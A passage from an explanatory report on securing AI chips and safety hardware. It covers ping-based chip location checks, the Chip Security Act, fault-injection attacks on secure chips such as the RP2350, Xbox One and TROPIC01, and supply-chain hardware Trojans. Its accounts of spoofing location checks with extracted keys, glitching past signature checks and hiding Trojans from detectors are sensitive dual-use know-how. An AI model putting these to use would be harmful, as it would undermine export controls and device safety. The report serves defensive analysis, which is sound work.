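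The method is attestation with a stopwatch. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it and replies. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If the reply comes back after *t* seconds, the distance *d* to the chip cannot be more than

*d* ≤ 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres

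For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, *t* is 0.01 and the limit is 1,000 kilometres.

Suppose an exporter sends an accelerator to a data centre just outside Singapore. A landmark in the city sends it a challenge and receives the reply 2 milliseconds later, so the accelerator must be within 200 kilometres of the landmark. If a smuggler had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. The smuggler could leave a relay in Singapore to forward the challenge, but the message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

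Cables rarely run straight, routers queue messages, and the chip needs time to sign its reply, all of which add delay. An owner can add more on purpose, but this can only make the chip seem farther away. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, since the chip must be within the distance limit for each landmark.

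The regulator's formula has to allow for signals that travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, because radio travels that fast through air. A private radio link could cover almost 1,500 kilometres each way in a 10-millisecond round trip. Subtracting the chip's usual signing time would tighten the limit, but an owner who found a way to sign faster could then keep the chip farther away than the limit.

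A smuggler who extracts the accelerator's private key can defeat this method completely. A cheap computer in Singapore could use the key to sign the challenge in the accelerator's name and reply in 2 milliseconds while the accelerator works in Shenzhen. The smuggler could put the computer next to any landmark. Location checks, a popular answer to TEE.fail, therefore do not solve the problem if they rely on keys that the same attacker can extract. TEE.fail did not recover keys from Nvidia's GPUs, so it does not show how hard it would be to copy the key that a GPU would use for location checks.

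A smuggler can also leave the chip offline. It will then miss its checks, and the regulator will know something is wrong but not where the chip is. IAPS suggests combining the checks with a central chip register, which would at least show who last had the missing chip.

### CSET's comparison of tracking methods

In a 2026 report, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared ways of tracking AI chips, including inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and geolocation. CSET assessed whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and delay-based checks, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four criteria.

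The group then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of ping-based checks and physical inspections. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. Feldgoise nevertheless says that ping-based checks have serious limitations, and recommends keeping inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. Pings are cheap enough to repeat often, but an inspector can see when the machine answering them is not an accelerator.

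Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but considers it impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. This modest claim suits export controls, where catching a large share of smuggled chips is useful even if some get through. An agreement between states to limit training runs would need more reliable checks, because one undetected data centre could be enough to break it.

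### The Chip Security Act

A bill before the US Congress would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. The version published by Huizenga's office in May 2025, *Chip Security Act* (2025), rested partly on the hope that better detection of smuggling would allow looser export rules for friendly countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

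Supporters then sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. By 4 December 2026 they had nearly succeeded. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last leader whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the negotiators had made minimal changes. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to vote on the whole package.

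The wording that Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the defence bill in June gives a good idea of what the law might require. Under Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. It could choose among several kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site
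- regular statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips and controls them securely
- ping-based location checks using a trusted landmark server
- other methods that the department finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The text calls the company's statements "attestations", but they are formal declarations by people, with no signature from the chip. An exporter could therefore comply without any of the technology in this section, if the department allowed it. The amendment also does not direct the department to require new hardware for location checks or a way of disabling chips. Pings would have to rely on whatever keys and firmware the chips already have.

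The Chip Security Act's wording became softer as it moved through Congress. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's March version, which required a rule for reporting chips that fail a check, including any evidence of tampering. Under the June amendment, the rule "may" require such reports. Rehman, who has no legal training, also notes that the deadline for the first mechanisms has moved from 180 days to a year, and objects that "periodic" inspections would let owners move chips before the inspectors arrive. The text allows surprise inspections but does not require them.

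One provision would require the department to assess, within two years and then annually for three more, how easily someone could disable or manipulate the tracking methods and what it would cost to do so on a large scale. TEE.fail shows why the estimate needs repeating, since the supposed price of watching a memory bus fell from $170,000 to under $1,000. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the programme would cost the government $12 million up to 2031, mostly for ten extra employees, which is a small sum compared with the trade it regulates.

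### Whether tracking is feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, published by Hindustan Times, executives said compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, and other trade groups said it would give Chinese rivals more of the world market.

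However, Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill who has designed chips himself, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and quotes their reaction as Foster remembers it: "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not reply to requests for comment, so the claim rests on the memory of Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

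Other evidence supports Foster's position. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Eastland describes as able to track chips' locations for government audits. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible when customers cooperate. Neither Foster's conversation nor Nvidia's announcement establishes whether tracking works against a customer who is willing to open the server and copy a key.

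Even perfect location tracking would not detect remote use of chips. If a Chinese developer rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, every accelerator there will still respond to its landmark from the right place. The Commerce Department addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters in China. To enforce the rule, the department has to find out who the data centres' customers are.

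## Fault injection: making a correct check give the wrong answer

Signature checks, version counters and attestation all depend on the chip computing correctly. In fault injection, an attacker with physical access to the device disturbs the chip so that it computes wrongly at a chosen moment. For example, if the attacker briefly lowers the supply voltage just as the limiter's boot ROM compares two digests, the processor may skip the instruction that rejects a bad file and then continue as normal. The chip then starts a forged limiter, even though the code has no flaw and the attacker has no key.

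### How a disturbance becomes a wrong answer

A digital chip works in steps set by its clock. At each tick, storage cells called flip-flops capture the results of the logic in front of them, and the next step starts from those values. The results must therefore settle before the tick:

*t*(logic) + *t*(setup) ≤ *T*

Here *t*(logic) is the time signals take to pass through the logic, *t*(setup) is the short time for which a flip-flop needs a steady input, and *T* is the time between clock ticks. A drop in voltage, which one user's circuits can cause in another's on a shared FPGA, lengthens *t*(logic), while an early clock tick shortens *T*. Either can make a flip-flop capture an old or half-finished value. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites experiments in which voltage and clock glitches produced identical faults.

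An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil held over the chip induces currents in the wiring below. Researchers think this upsets the timing too, and may disturb flip-flops directly as they capture a value. Laser light frees electric charge in the silicon, and the resulting current can flip a single stored bit.

The effect depends on what the corrupted value was used for. If it was part of an instruction, the processor may do something else or nothing at all. If it was the stored speed limit, one flipped bit could change 250 millimetres a second to 2,298. Most attempts have no effect or crash the chip, because only a narrow range of disturbance strengths produces a useful fault. The attacker can restart the chip and try again, and may need only one success.

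Software can also flip bits, as GPUBreach did in a graphics card's memory, but the attacks below require physical access to the device.

### What the methods cost

| Method | Access needed | Precision | Typical equipment cost | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock glitch | Power or clock connections on the board | Affects much of the chip, so the attacker relies on timing | $50 to $600 | Often some changes to the board |
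| Electromagnetic pulse | A coil close to the chip | A small area, but not a single bit | $4,000 to over $10,000 | None to the package, in many cases |
| Laser | Bare silicon, usually from the back | As fine as a single bit | $500 to over $50,000 | Part of the package, though the chip still works |

The costs are Liu and colleagues' estimates. They also quote success rates of 1.4 per cent for voltage and clock glitches, about 2 per cent for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100 per cent for lasers. Each rate comes from a different experiment on a different target, so the comparison is rough. Electromagnetic pulses are attractive largely because they work through a closed package, as *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) points out.

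Laser fault injection equipment is becoming cheaper. According to *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection*, a Finnish security firm has published a design that anyone can build for about $500. A cheap rig is less precise than laboratory equipment, but some targets don't require that precision.

### GlitchLab: automating the search

Much of the work in fault injection is finding a disturbance with the right strength, length and timing. Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), who work for Keysight, a seller of fault-injection equipment, automate this search in *GlitchLab*. Their software applies a voltage glitch, classifies the chip's response and uses the result to choose the next glitch. A crash suggests that the glitch was too strong, and a normal reply suggests that it was too weak.

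Two search methods, tested on three copies of an unprotected test board, both found a working fault in every campaign. The median time to the first fault was between two and six seconds for an encryption routine and a simple loop. For a password check, where the fault made the board accept a wrong password, the median was 34 seconds with one method and 142 seconds with the other. Two general-purpose optimisation methods failed on the password check in 5,000 attempts, although they had to search a much wider range of timings.

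These times don't include setting up the bench or finding roughly when the check happens. The board also sent a signal to start each attempt, which a commercial product would not normally do. For the encryption routine, the researchers also had a language model, Grok 4.6, suggest when to inject the fault, based on measurements of the running chip. On two sets of measurements, its suggestions led to the right period after 18 and 84 attempts, compared with 129 and 205 for a standard ranking.

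In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, a correct password check with no protection against faults lasted only a minute or two once the bench was ready. They do not claim that their results carry over to other chips or to commercial firmware. But if the limiter's boot ROM had only an ordinary signature check, the firm should expect a similar attacker to get past it.

### Defences on the RP2350

Raspberry Pi designed its RP2350 microcontroller, released in August 2024, to resist such attacks. It has four kinds of defence that are common in secure chips:

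- **Glitch detectors** are small circuits containing two storage cells that should always agree. A disturbance can make them disagree, and the chip then resets.
- **Repeated checks** make the processor work out an important value twice and stop if the answers differ. The RP2350 also counts the steps of critical code to reveal skipped ones.
- **Random timing** adds unpredictable delays, so that an attacker can't strike at the same moment on every attempt.
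- **Redundant encoding** stores a critical setting as several bits. The RP2350 holds eight copies of the setting that disables debugging and treats it as on if at least three copies are on. To turn it off, a fault would have to falsify six of them.

Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* announced four winners and described a fifth attack by Hextree, a team the company had hired to test the chip.

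Aedan Cullen briefly cut the power to a chip's one-time-programmable memory, which holds its security settings. To detect such power cuts, the chip reads a known word shortly before the settings and checks that it is correct. But when the power failed just after that read, the memory kept returning the known word in place of the settings. Read as a setting, that word happened to enable debugging. The chip stored eight copies of the setting, but they gave no protection because a single power cut changed what the chip read for all of them. The chip's glitch detectors did not monitor the memory's power supply.

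Marius Muench used a voltage glitch to make the chip skip one instruction while handling a reboot command, and the chip then ran unsigned code. Raspberry Pi had hardened the code that received the command, but a later routine used the values it was given without checking them. According to *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the glitch detectors were also calibrated for the chip's normal clock, while this code ran on a slower one. Muench took several months to find the attack.

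*Laser Fault Injection on a Budget* (courk, 2025) describes a low-cost laser system built by Kévin Courdesses, who writes as courk. One pulse made the chip compute the digest of genuine firmware instead of the attacker's. The signature was valid for the genuine firmware, so the check passed and the chip ran the attacker's firmware.

Hextree used electromagnetic pulses to disturb two instructions that lock pages of the one-time-programmable memory. The glitch detectors sit at particular places on the chip and can miss a pulse aimed elsewhere. Hextree also found that an attacker can measure the random delays from outside the chip and adjust the timing of each pulse.

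In the fifth attack, the security firm IOActive injected no fault but used an ion beam to image the memory's antifuses and read its bits in combined pairs. Reading a public key's digest this way would not help anyone forge the limiter's signature, because the digest does not need to be secret. However, a secret key kept in the same kind of memory may be at risk.

Muench and colleagues report that two later versions of the chip, A3 and A4, fixed the four fault attacks, but they list no fix for the ion-beam attack. Raspberry Pi said that it had overestimated its glitch detectors, the difficulty of injecting several faults reliably, and the cost of laser attacks.

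### How much glitch detectors help

IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* measured how the detectors affected ordinary voltage glitches. With the detectors off, the best campaign disrupted a test program in almost 14 per cent of attempts. The second-lowest of the four sensitivity settings made no difference, and the next reduced the rate only to about 7 per cent. At the highest setting, about one attempt in 625,000 succeeded without setting off a detector.

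That is a large improvement, but the equipment made 30 attempts a second, so an attack succeeded in less than six hours on average. IOActive worked under ideal conditions, with a precise timing signal and a program that constantly repeated the vulnerable instruction. It estimates that a real attack by this method might take several months. A designer therefore needs to know both the chance that an attempt will succeed and how many attempts an attacker can make in a day.

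### Restoring debugging that fuses had disabled

Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (September 2026) describes a more expensive attack on the A4 version of the RP2350. Donjon is the security research team at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for storing cryptocurrency keys. The team switched on secure boot, permanently disabled debugging and set the glitch detectors to their highest sensitivity. A debugging connection lets an engineer halt the processor and read its memory, so manufacturers usually disable it before selling a product.

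The eight copies of the debugging setting are hard to falsify, but the chip also has a register that trusted software can use to override them. Two bits in that register were enough to give a debugger full access to one of the two processor cores. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) describes how the team found these bits using the faint infrared glow that transistors give off when they switch. The researchers ran their own software on the chip to switch the register's bits repeatedly, and photographed the glow for about 11 hours for each comparison. The pictures narrowed the search enough that the team found two sensitive spots after scanning about 0.006 per cent of the chip's logic area with the laser.

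Laser pulses at those spots set the two bits and restored debugging until the next full restart. The register also has lock bits, but they only block changes made by software.

The researchers still could not read the test secret, because the chip's firmware blocks access to it at every start. They used a rescue reset, a recovery feature that halts the chip before its firmware runs, and then read the secret through the debugger. Only the firmware's temporary lock had prevented trusted software from reading the secret, because the fuses permitted it.

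The researchers tested one chip, using equipment that cost about $250,000, and had to cut away part of the package. Within those limits, the result undermines the statement in Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features* that security features cannot be turned off once they are on. The fuses still held the right setting, but the chip no longer enforced it. Plin concludes that protecting a stored rule from faults does not protect the circuit that applies it. A designer could make this attack harder by removing the override or giving its register the same redundant encoding as the fuses.

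The equivalent mistake in the robot limiter would be to store eight copies of the speed limit in fuses and then load the limit into a single unprotected register for the comparison circuit to use.

### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose an attacker has tuned a glitch so that each attempt gets past the limiter's signature check with probability *p* = 0.01. The attacker needs 1/*p*, or 100, attempts on average, and has a 63 per cent chance of success within 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance within 300.

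Suppose the chip checks the signature twice, and the attacker has to defeat both checks during the same start-up. If the two faults are independent, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the average number of attempts needed rises to 10,000.

Two checks in one chip are rarely independent. They may use the same power supply, read the same stored result or call the same routine. Suppose that a tenth of the faults that defeat the first check defeat the second as well. An attempt can then succeed in two ways:

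- One fault defeats both checks, with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- One fault defeats only the first check, and a separate fault defeats the second, with probability 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.00009.

The total is 0.00109, so the attacker needs about 900 attempts. The shared weakness removes more than 90% of the protection the second check seemed to offer.

Adding more checks of the same kind barely helps. If a fraction *c* of successful faults defeats all *n* checks at once, the chance per attempt is

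*P* = *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*n*

and the first term does not depend on *n*.

| Design, with *p* = 0.01 | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| One check | 100 |
| Two independent checks | 10,000 |
| Two checks, with a tenth of successful faults defeating both | About 900 |
| Three checks, with a tenth of successful faults defeating all | About 1,000 |
| Two checks, with a hundredth of successful faults defeating both | About 5,000 |

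Adding a third check raises the average number of attempts needed by about 80, and even a hundred checks would leave that average at 1,000. Reducing the shared faults from a tenth to a hundredth adds about 4,000 attempts without another check. In Cullen's attack on the RP2350, an extreme case of a shared fault, one power cut affected all eight copies of the setting.

In a limiter where two chips must both approve each movement, the checks would be more independent if the chips had separate power supplies and clocks and ran different code.

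### The Xbox One: two faults in one start-up

Microsoft's Xbox One games console, released in 2013, resisted attacks on its boot ROM for about 12 years. In 2026 the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented "Bliss", which defeats the boot ROM of early models with two voltage glitches. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* describes the target as a small security processor that controls how the whole system starts. Its protections included random delays, error correction on the instructions it read, and no working debugging connection.

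The first glitch made the processor skip the code that sets up memory protection. The second disturbed the processor as it copied data from the console's flash memory, which an attacker can change, and made it run instructions hidden in that data. Each glitch worked about 1 per cent of the time, and both worked in about one start-up in 10,000, as the formula for independent faults predicts. At one attempt a second, 10,000 attempts would take under three hours. Gaasedelen first had to restart the console up to millions of times to tune the glitches, but anyone with the same model could reuse the results.

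The console required two kinds of signature on its software, but the attack took control before the processor had checked any signature. Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles because the code is permanent. Jacobs notes in *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One* that the practical harm may be small because newer consoles have largely replaced this one.

### TROPIC01: two faults on separate occasions

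The multiplication applies only when both faults must happen in the same attempt. TROPIC01 is a secure element, a small chip that stores keys, and its maker, Tropic Square, publishes most of its design. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* reports an attack that needed one fault to make the chip accept a forged update and another to make it run the forged firmware at start-up.

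The chip kept the forged update in its memory after the first fault, so the researchers could restart it and retry the second fault as many times as they needed. With *p* = 0.01 for each fault, the average would be 100 + 100 = 200 attempts rather than 10,000. The real attack took about an hour. The researchers had learned from the public code that the boot ROM made its final comparison only once, although another routine on the same chip made a similar comparison twice to resist faults. The chip also had laser detectors, but hitting some of the sensitive spots did not set them off.

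Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026) points out that the attacker has to repeat the second fault at every start, so an ordinary restart would restore the protection. But a robot arm that runs for months between restarts could stay unprotected for that long.

Tropic Square suggested turning off the mode in which the chip accepts updates, so that an attacker would need an extra fault to re-enter it. Ledger Donjon tested this and found that the extra fault worked almost 90 per cent of the time. The attack therefore needed only about a ninth more attempts on average (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11) and still took less than an hour.

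The chip's PIN-protected secrets, which are in a separate hardware block, took longer to reach. Ledger's researchers tried for a month and failed. Tropic Square then used its knowledge of the design to find a way in, and Ledger found one after learning that it was possible. Tropic Square is withholding the details until spring 2027.

Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) says the attack requires equipment costing more than €30,000 and rates the flaw as medium severity. Tropic Square planned to deliver chips with a hardware repair in late 2026. Trezor's *TROPIC01 chip vulnerability disclosure* says the flaw alone does not defeat the Trezor Safe 7, a wallet that contains the chip, because the wallet has other protections. Tropic Square and Trezor have products to defend, and Ledger sells a rival wallet, but the researchers and the manufacturer agree on how the attack works.

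### When faults become reliable

A second check adds little if an attacker can defeat each check almost every time. In *DeepCover DS28C36*, Abdellatif and Hériveaux studied a security chip that withstood single laser faults. They succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts when they used two laser pulses.

Microchip's ATECC family shows how manufacturers and attackers respond to each other. *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) reports that Ledger defeated one version with a single laser fault and its successor with two. Microchip then released another version with new countermeasures, but Hériveaux found three vulnerabilities in other commands. All the versions had the same silicon and differed only in their permanent code, so the memory, which was the weak point, stayed the same.

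Another defence is to limit the number of attempts. Suppose the limiter detects every failed attempt and locks itself permanently after 256. With a single check, the attacker still has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding before it locks. Two independent checks reduce this to 2.5 per cent, but two that share a tenth of their faults reduce it only to 24 per cent. The drawback is that electrical noise in the factory might trigger the lock and disable a working arm.

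Tangem's wallet cards appear to have a counter like this. Each card contains a Samsung chip certified to EAL6+, a high security level, and the cards stopped working permanently after roughly 256 detected faults. Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes how the team's equipment cut the power before the card could finish recording a fault, which was possible because recording takes time and draws a recognisable amount of power. A counter is safer if the chip records each attempt before it begins the check and erases the record only after a success.

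With the counter bypassed, one laser pulse let the researchers set a new password without knowing the old one, because Tangem's firmware checked only once whether the card was in its password-recovery state. They then reproduced the attack on two more cards, in about two hours each. Tangem cannot update cards it has already sold. Ledger recommends checking the state at several points in the code and storing it as a long pattern of bits, so that flipping one bit produces an invalid value instead of changing "no" to "yes".

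### What small chips reveal about AI accelerators

Almost all of these targets were microcontrollers or security chips, which are cheap, draw little power and are easy to restart. A data-centre accelerator is far larger, costs thousands of dollars and has much smaller transistors. Its power network may also make a brief voltage drop harder to produce. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found single-bit laser faults feasible, with some limitations, on chips with 45-nanometre features, but current accelerators have much finer features. Success rates and costs measured on small chips therefore may not apply to accelerators.

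The physical principles do carry over, and an attacker may not have to disturb the whole accelerator. The Xbox One has a large main chip, but Gaasedelen attacked only the small processor that checks the console's start-up code. An accelerator's licence check may likewise run on a small security processor. Researchers have also used fault attacks on larger chips. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) examines Nvidia's Tegra X2, a processor for embedded computers, and *EMMap* (2025) cites a 2021 fault attack on the technology that protects cloud customers' data on AMD's server processors.

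Some experiments have targeted AI hardware directly. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, fired electromagnetic pulses at a small USB accelerator running image classifiers. At the most sensitive spots, between 18 and 31 per cent of single pulses cut a classifier's accuracy below 5 per cent. The damage lasted until someone reloaded the model. Pulses had the same effect while the accelerator was idle, so checking the model only when it loads would miss the change. Kučerák and colleagues suggest regularly testing the device on images with known answers. *FATCAT* (2026) used similar pulses on an Nvidia Jetson module running small language models.

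An attacker can ruin a classifier's answers with almost any large error. Getting past a licence check or resetting a usage counter is harder, because the attacker needs one particular error and a device that keeps working afterwards.

The owner of a data centre also has an advantage over most of these researchers, because a fault found by ruining a few accelerators may work on thousands of identical ones, as the fault Ledger found did on other Tangem cards. But if the attack requires a laser and hours of preparation for each chip, repeating it across the data centre could cost more than it gains. One proposed defence relies on this cost per chip, and spreads thousands of separate licence checks across each one. The calculation with two checks applies there too, so the number of checks matters less than whether one disturbance, such as a fault in a shared power supply or clock, can defeat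 many of them at once.

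## Compromise before delivery: design, manufacture and signing keys

An attacker who reaches a chip before delivery can add a backdoor that bypasses its checks. Suppose an engineer at the chip maker changes the boot ROM so that it accepts a second public key as well as the robot firm's. The finished chip still rejects every forged file the firm tries, because the firm doesn't have the second private key. The version counter works, and the attestation key is genuine, so a remote verifier receives a valid report. None of these checks can reveal the change, because they all run on the chip or rely on what it reports.

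### Trojans, counterfeits, interception and accidents

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits made during design or manufacture. Many Trojans have a trigger, which is activated by a rare event, and a payload, which does the harm. In the limiter, the trigger might be one particular 64-bit value in the stream of commands, and the payload might make the comparison circuit approve any speed. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it, because trying every possible value would take about 585 years at a billion values a second.

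A counterfeit is a chip sold as something it isn't, often a used or cheaper part with a new label. The seller usually wants money, although a spy could supply a copy with a harmful function. In an interception, someone swaps or modifies a genuine product on its way to the customer. Accidental flaws can be hard to tell from deliberate Trojans. For example, the weakness behind JustSTART would look the same in silicon if an engineer had planted it.

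An inspector can find a counterfeit, or a change made in the factory, by comparing the chip with a clean copy of the design. This doesn't work if someone corrupted the design itself, because there is no clean copy. *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), the US National Security Agency's guidance on military systems that use FPGAs, concludes that no practical amount of evaluation can rule out a Trojan of this kind.

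### Ten threats to an FPGA

The guidance covers systems whose failure would cause "extremely grave harm", and it assumes that one or more people with security clearances may be working for the attacker. It lists ten threats, all of which could apply to the robot limiter:

| Threat | Example for the limiter | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known flaw in the FPGA or its software | The firm chooses a chip open to JustSTART | The firm's engineers, from security notices |
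| 2. Malicious counterfeit | A distributor supplies a copy that accepts any signature | The firm, by testing the chip's identity key and inspecting samples |
| 3. Compromised design work | An employee adds an exception to the comparison circuit | Reviewers and testers who did not write it |
| 4. Compromised assembly or key loading | The assembler adds its own public key | A separate team that reads back the stored keys |
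| 5. Compromised purchased circuit | A communications block can rewrite the limit | The firm, if it has readable source code |
| 6. Swapped configuration file | Someone replaces the bitstream in flash memory | The chip, through its signature check |
| 7. Swapped design software | A tampered copy adds a circuit to the bitstream | The firm, by repeating the build with another copy |
| 8. Malicious change to the FPGA model's design | Every chip of that model has a hidden way past the signature check | Possibly nobody outside the maker |
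| 9. Compromised ready-made circuit board | The board exposes a test connection | Engineers who trace its wiring |
| 10. Design software corrupted at its developer | The genuine software adds a circuit to the bitstream | The firm, by comparing the bitstream with the source |

### Purchased circuits and design software

The firm might write the comparison circuit itself but buy the block that receives commands from the planner. Suppliers often encrypt such blocks to prevent copying, but encryption also stops customers from inspecting them. The NSA tells military programmes to accept only readable source code and to have two cleared people review it. The supplier's signature shows that nobody changed the block after it was signed, but the block may already have contained a Trojan when the supplier signed it.

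The firm's own engineers can also plant a malicious circuit. The NSA recommends linking every function to a written requirement, so that reviewers can question any circuit without one. It also recommends separate design and test teams, because an engineer who did both jobs could hide an exception in the limiter and make sure no test reached it.

The design software then turns the source into a bitstream. To detect a tampered copy of the software, two administrators can install separately purchased copies of the same version on two computers and build the limiter from the same source. The two bitstreams should match, apart from details such as time stamps. This comparison can't detect tampering at the software's developer, because every customer then receives the same Trojan with a genuine signature.

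For that case, NSA recommends logical equivalence checking, in which a program tries to prove that the bitstream does exactly what the source describes. This is difficult because FPGA makers keep their bitstream formats secret and their software rearranges the logic to make it smaller or faster. NSA suggests repeating the check after each stage of the build, so that each comparison covers fewer changes.

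Some Trojans might also be detectable while the chip is running. *Trojan-Resilient NTT* (2026) protects a calculation used in post-quantum cryptography by checking for unusual delays and steps in the wrong order, whether the chip or the bitstream causes them. A limiter that allowed a forbidden speed in the usual number of steps would pass this kind of check.

### What an FPGA's maker can target

A factory that makes a fixed chip has the whole layout and can look for the best circuit to alter. An FPGA factory makes identical blank chips and doesn't know which will become robot limiters, or where on the chip the firm will put the comparison circuit. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest FPGAs as one option for guarantee processors. Users could load different arrangements of the same logic, which would make many Trojans impractical, and an FPGA's regular structure may be easier to inspect.

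This argument does not apply to the circuits that every customer uses. The signature check and key storage are in the same place on every chip of a given model. An attacker who planted a Trojan there could not single out the robot firm in advance, but could later use the Trojan to replace the limiter.

An attacker can also put a Trojan in the bitstream without altering the silicon. The firm can detect any change to its own limiter by comparing the bitstream with the original. It has no trusted original for a vision circuit from an outside supplier, so it has to look for signs of a Trojan in the bitstream itself.

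*Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* tested a machine-learning classifier to detect Trojans in bitstreams, using 1,383 bitstreams built from 23 benchmark designs. The classifier caught 127 malicious files and missed 7, with an overall accuracy of about 91 per cent. The researchers have not yet tested it against an attacker who deliberately disguises a Trojan.

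Trojan detectors that succeed on benchmarks may not work on real products. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, inserted Trojan-like patterns into circuits much larger than those in the benchmarks, without changing what the circuits did for users. Leading machine-learning detectors missed the patterns, even though the detectors analyzed descriptions of the circuits, which are easier to interpret than raw bitstreams.

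### Comparing chip images with design files

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, provides the best public evidence on finding changes made in a factory. It used four chips that Moos had designed and had manufactured, each in a different generation of technology, from 90 nanometres down to 28. The researchers could not alter the finished chips, so one team altered the design files instead. The team made ten small changes per chip by adding or replacing standard cells, the ready-made logic circuits from which designers assemble a chip.

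A second team did not know what the changes were or where to look. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the files.

| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
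| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for people to check by eye. All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on that chip, and that a clean room and a more specialised microscope should improve the results.

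The test was easier than a real search in one respect, because the first team placed its changes at random. A real attacker would choose cells that were useful to change and hard to tell apart.

### Cells that look alike and do opposite things

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images to test whether better pictures would be enough. They compared the positions of vias, the small vertical contacts that appear as bright dots, and combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise. With this method they found all 40 changes, including the three the earlier software had missed.

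Dorschel and colleagues also found cells that do different things but have identical via patterns. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none. Most pairs had opposite functions. For example, some buffers, which pass on a signal unchanged, had the same pattern as inverters, which reverse it. Cells on the 28-nanometre chip were also more alike on average, and the researchers expect the problem to get worse in newer generations.

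Researchers altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core, to show what an attacker could do. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the core treat every program as fully privileged. Any program could then read secret keys or bypass the start-up checks. The researchers did not manufacture the altered chips. Their Trojan has no trigger, so a test program that attempted a forbidden operation would expose it. A version that stayed hidden until triggered would need many more swaps.

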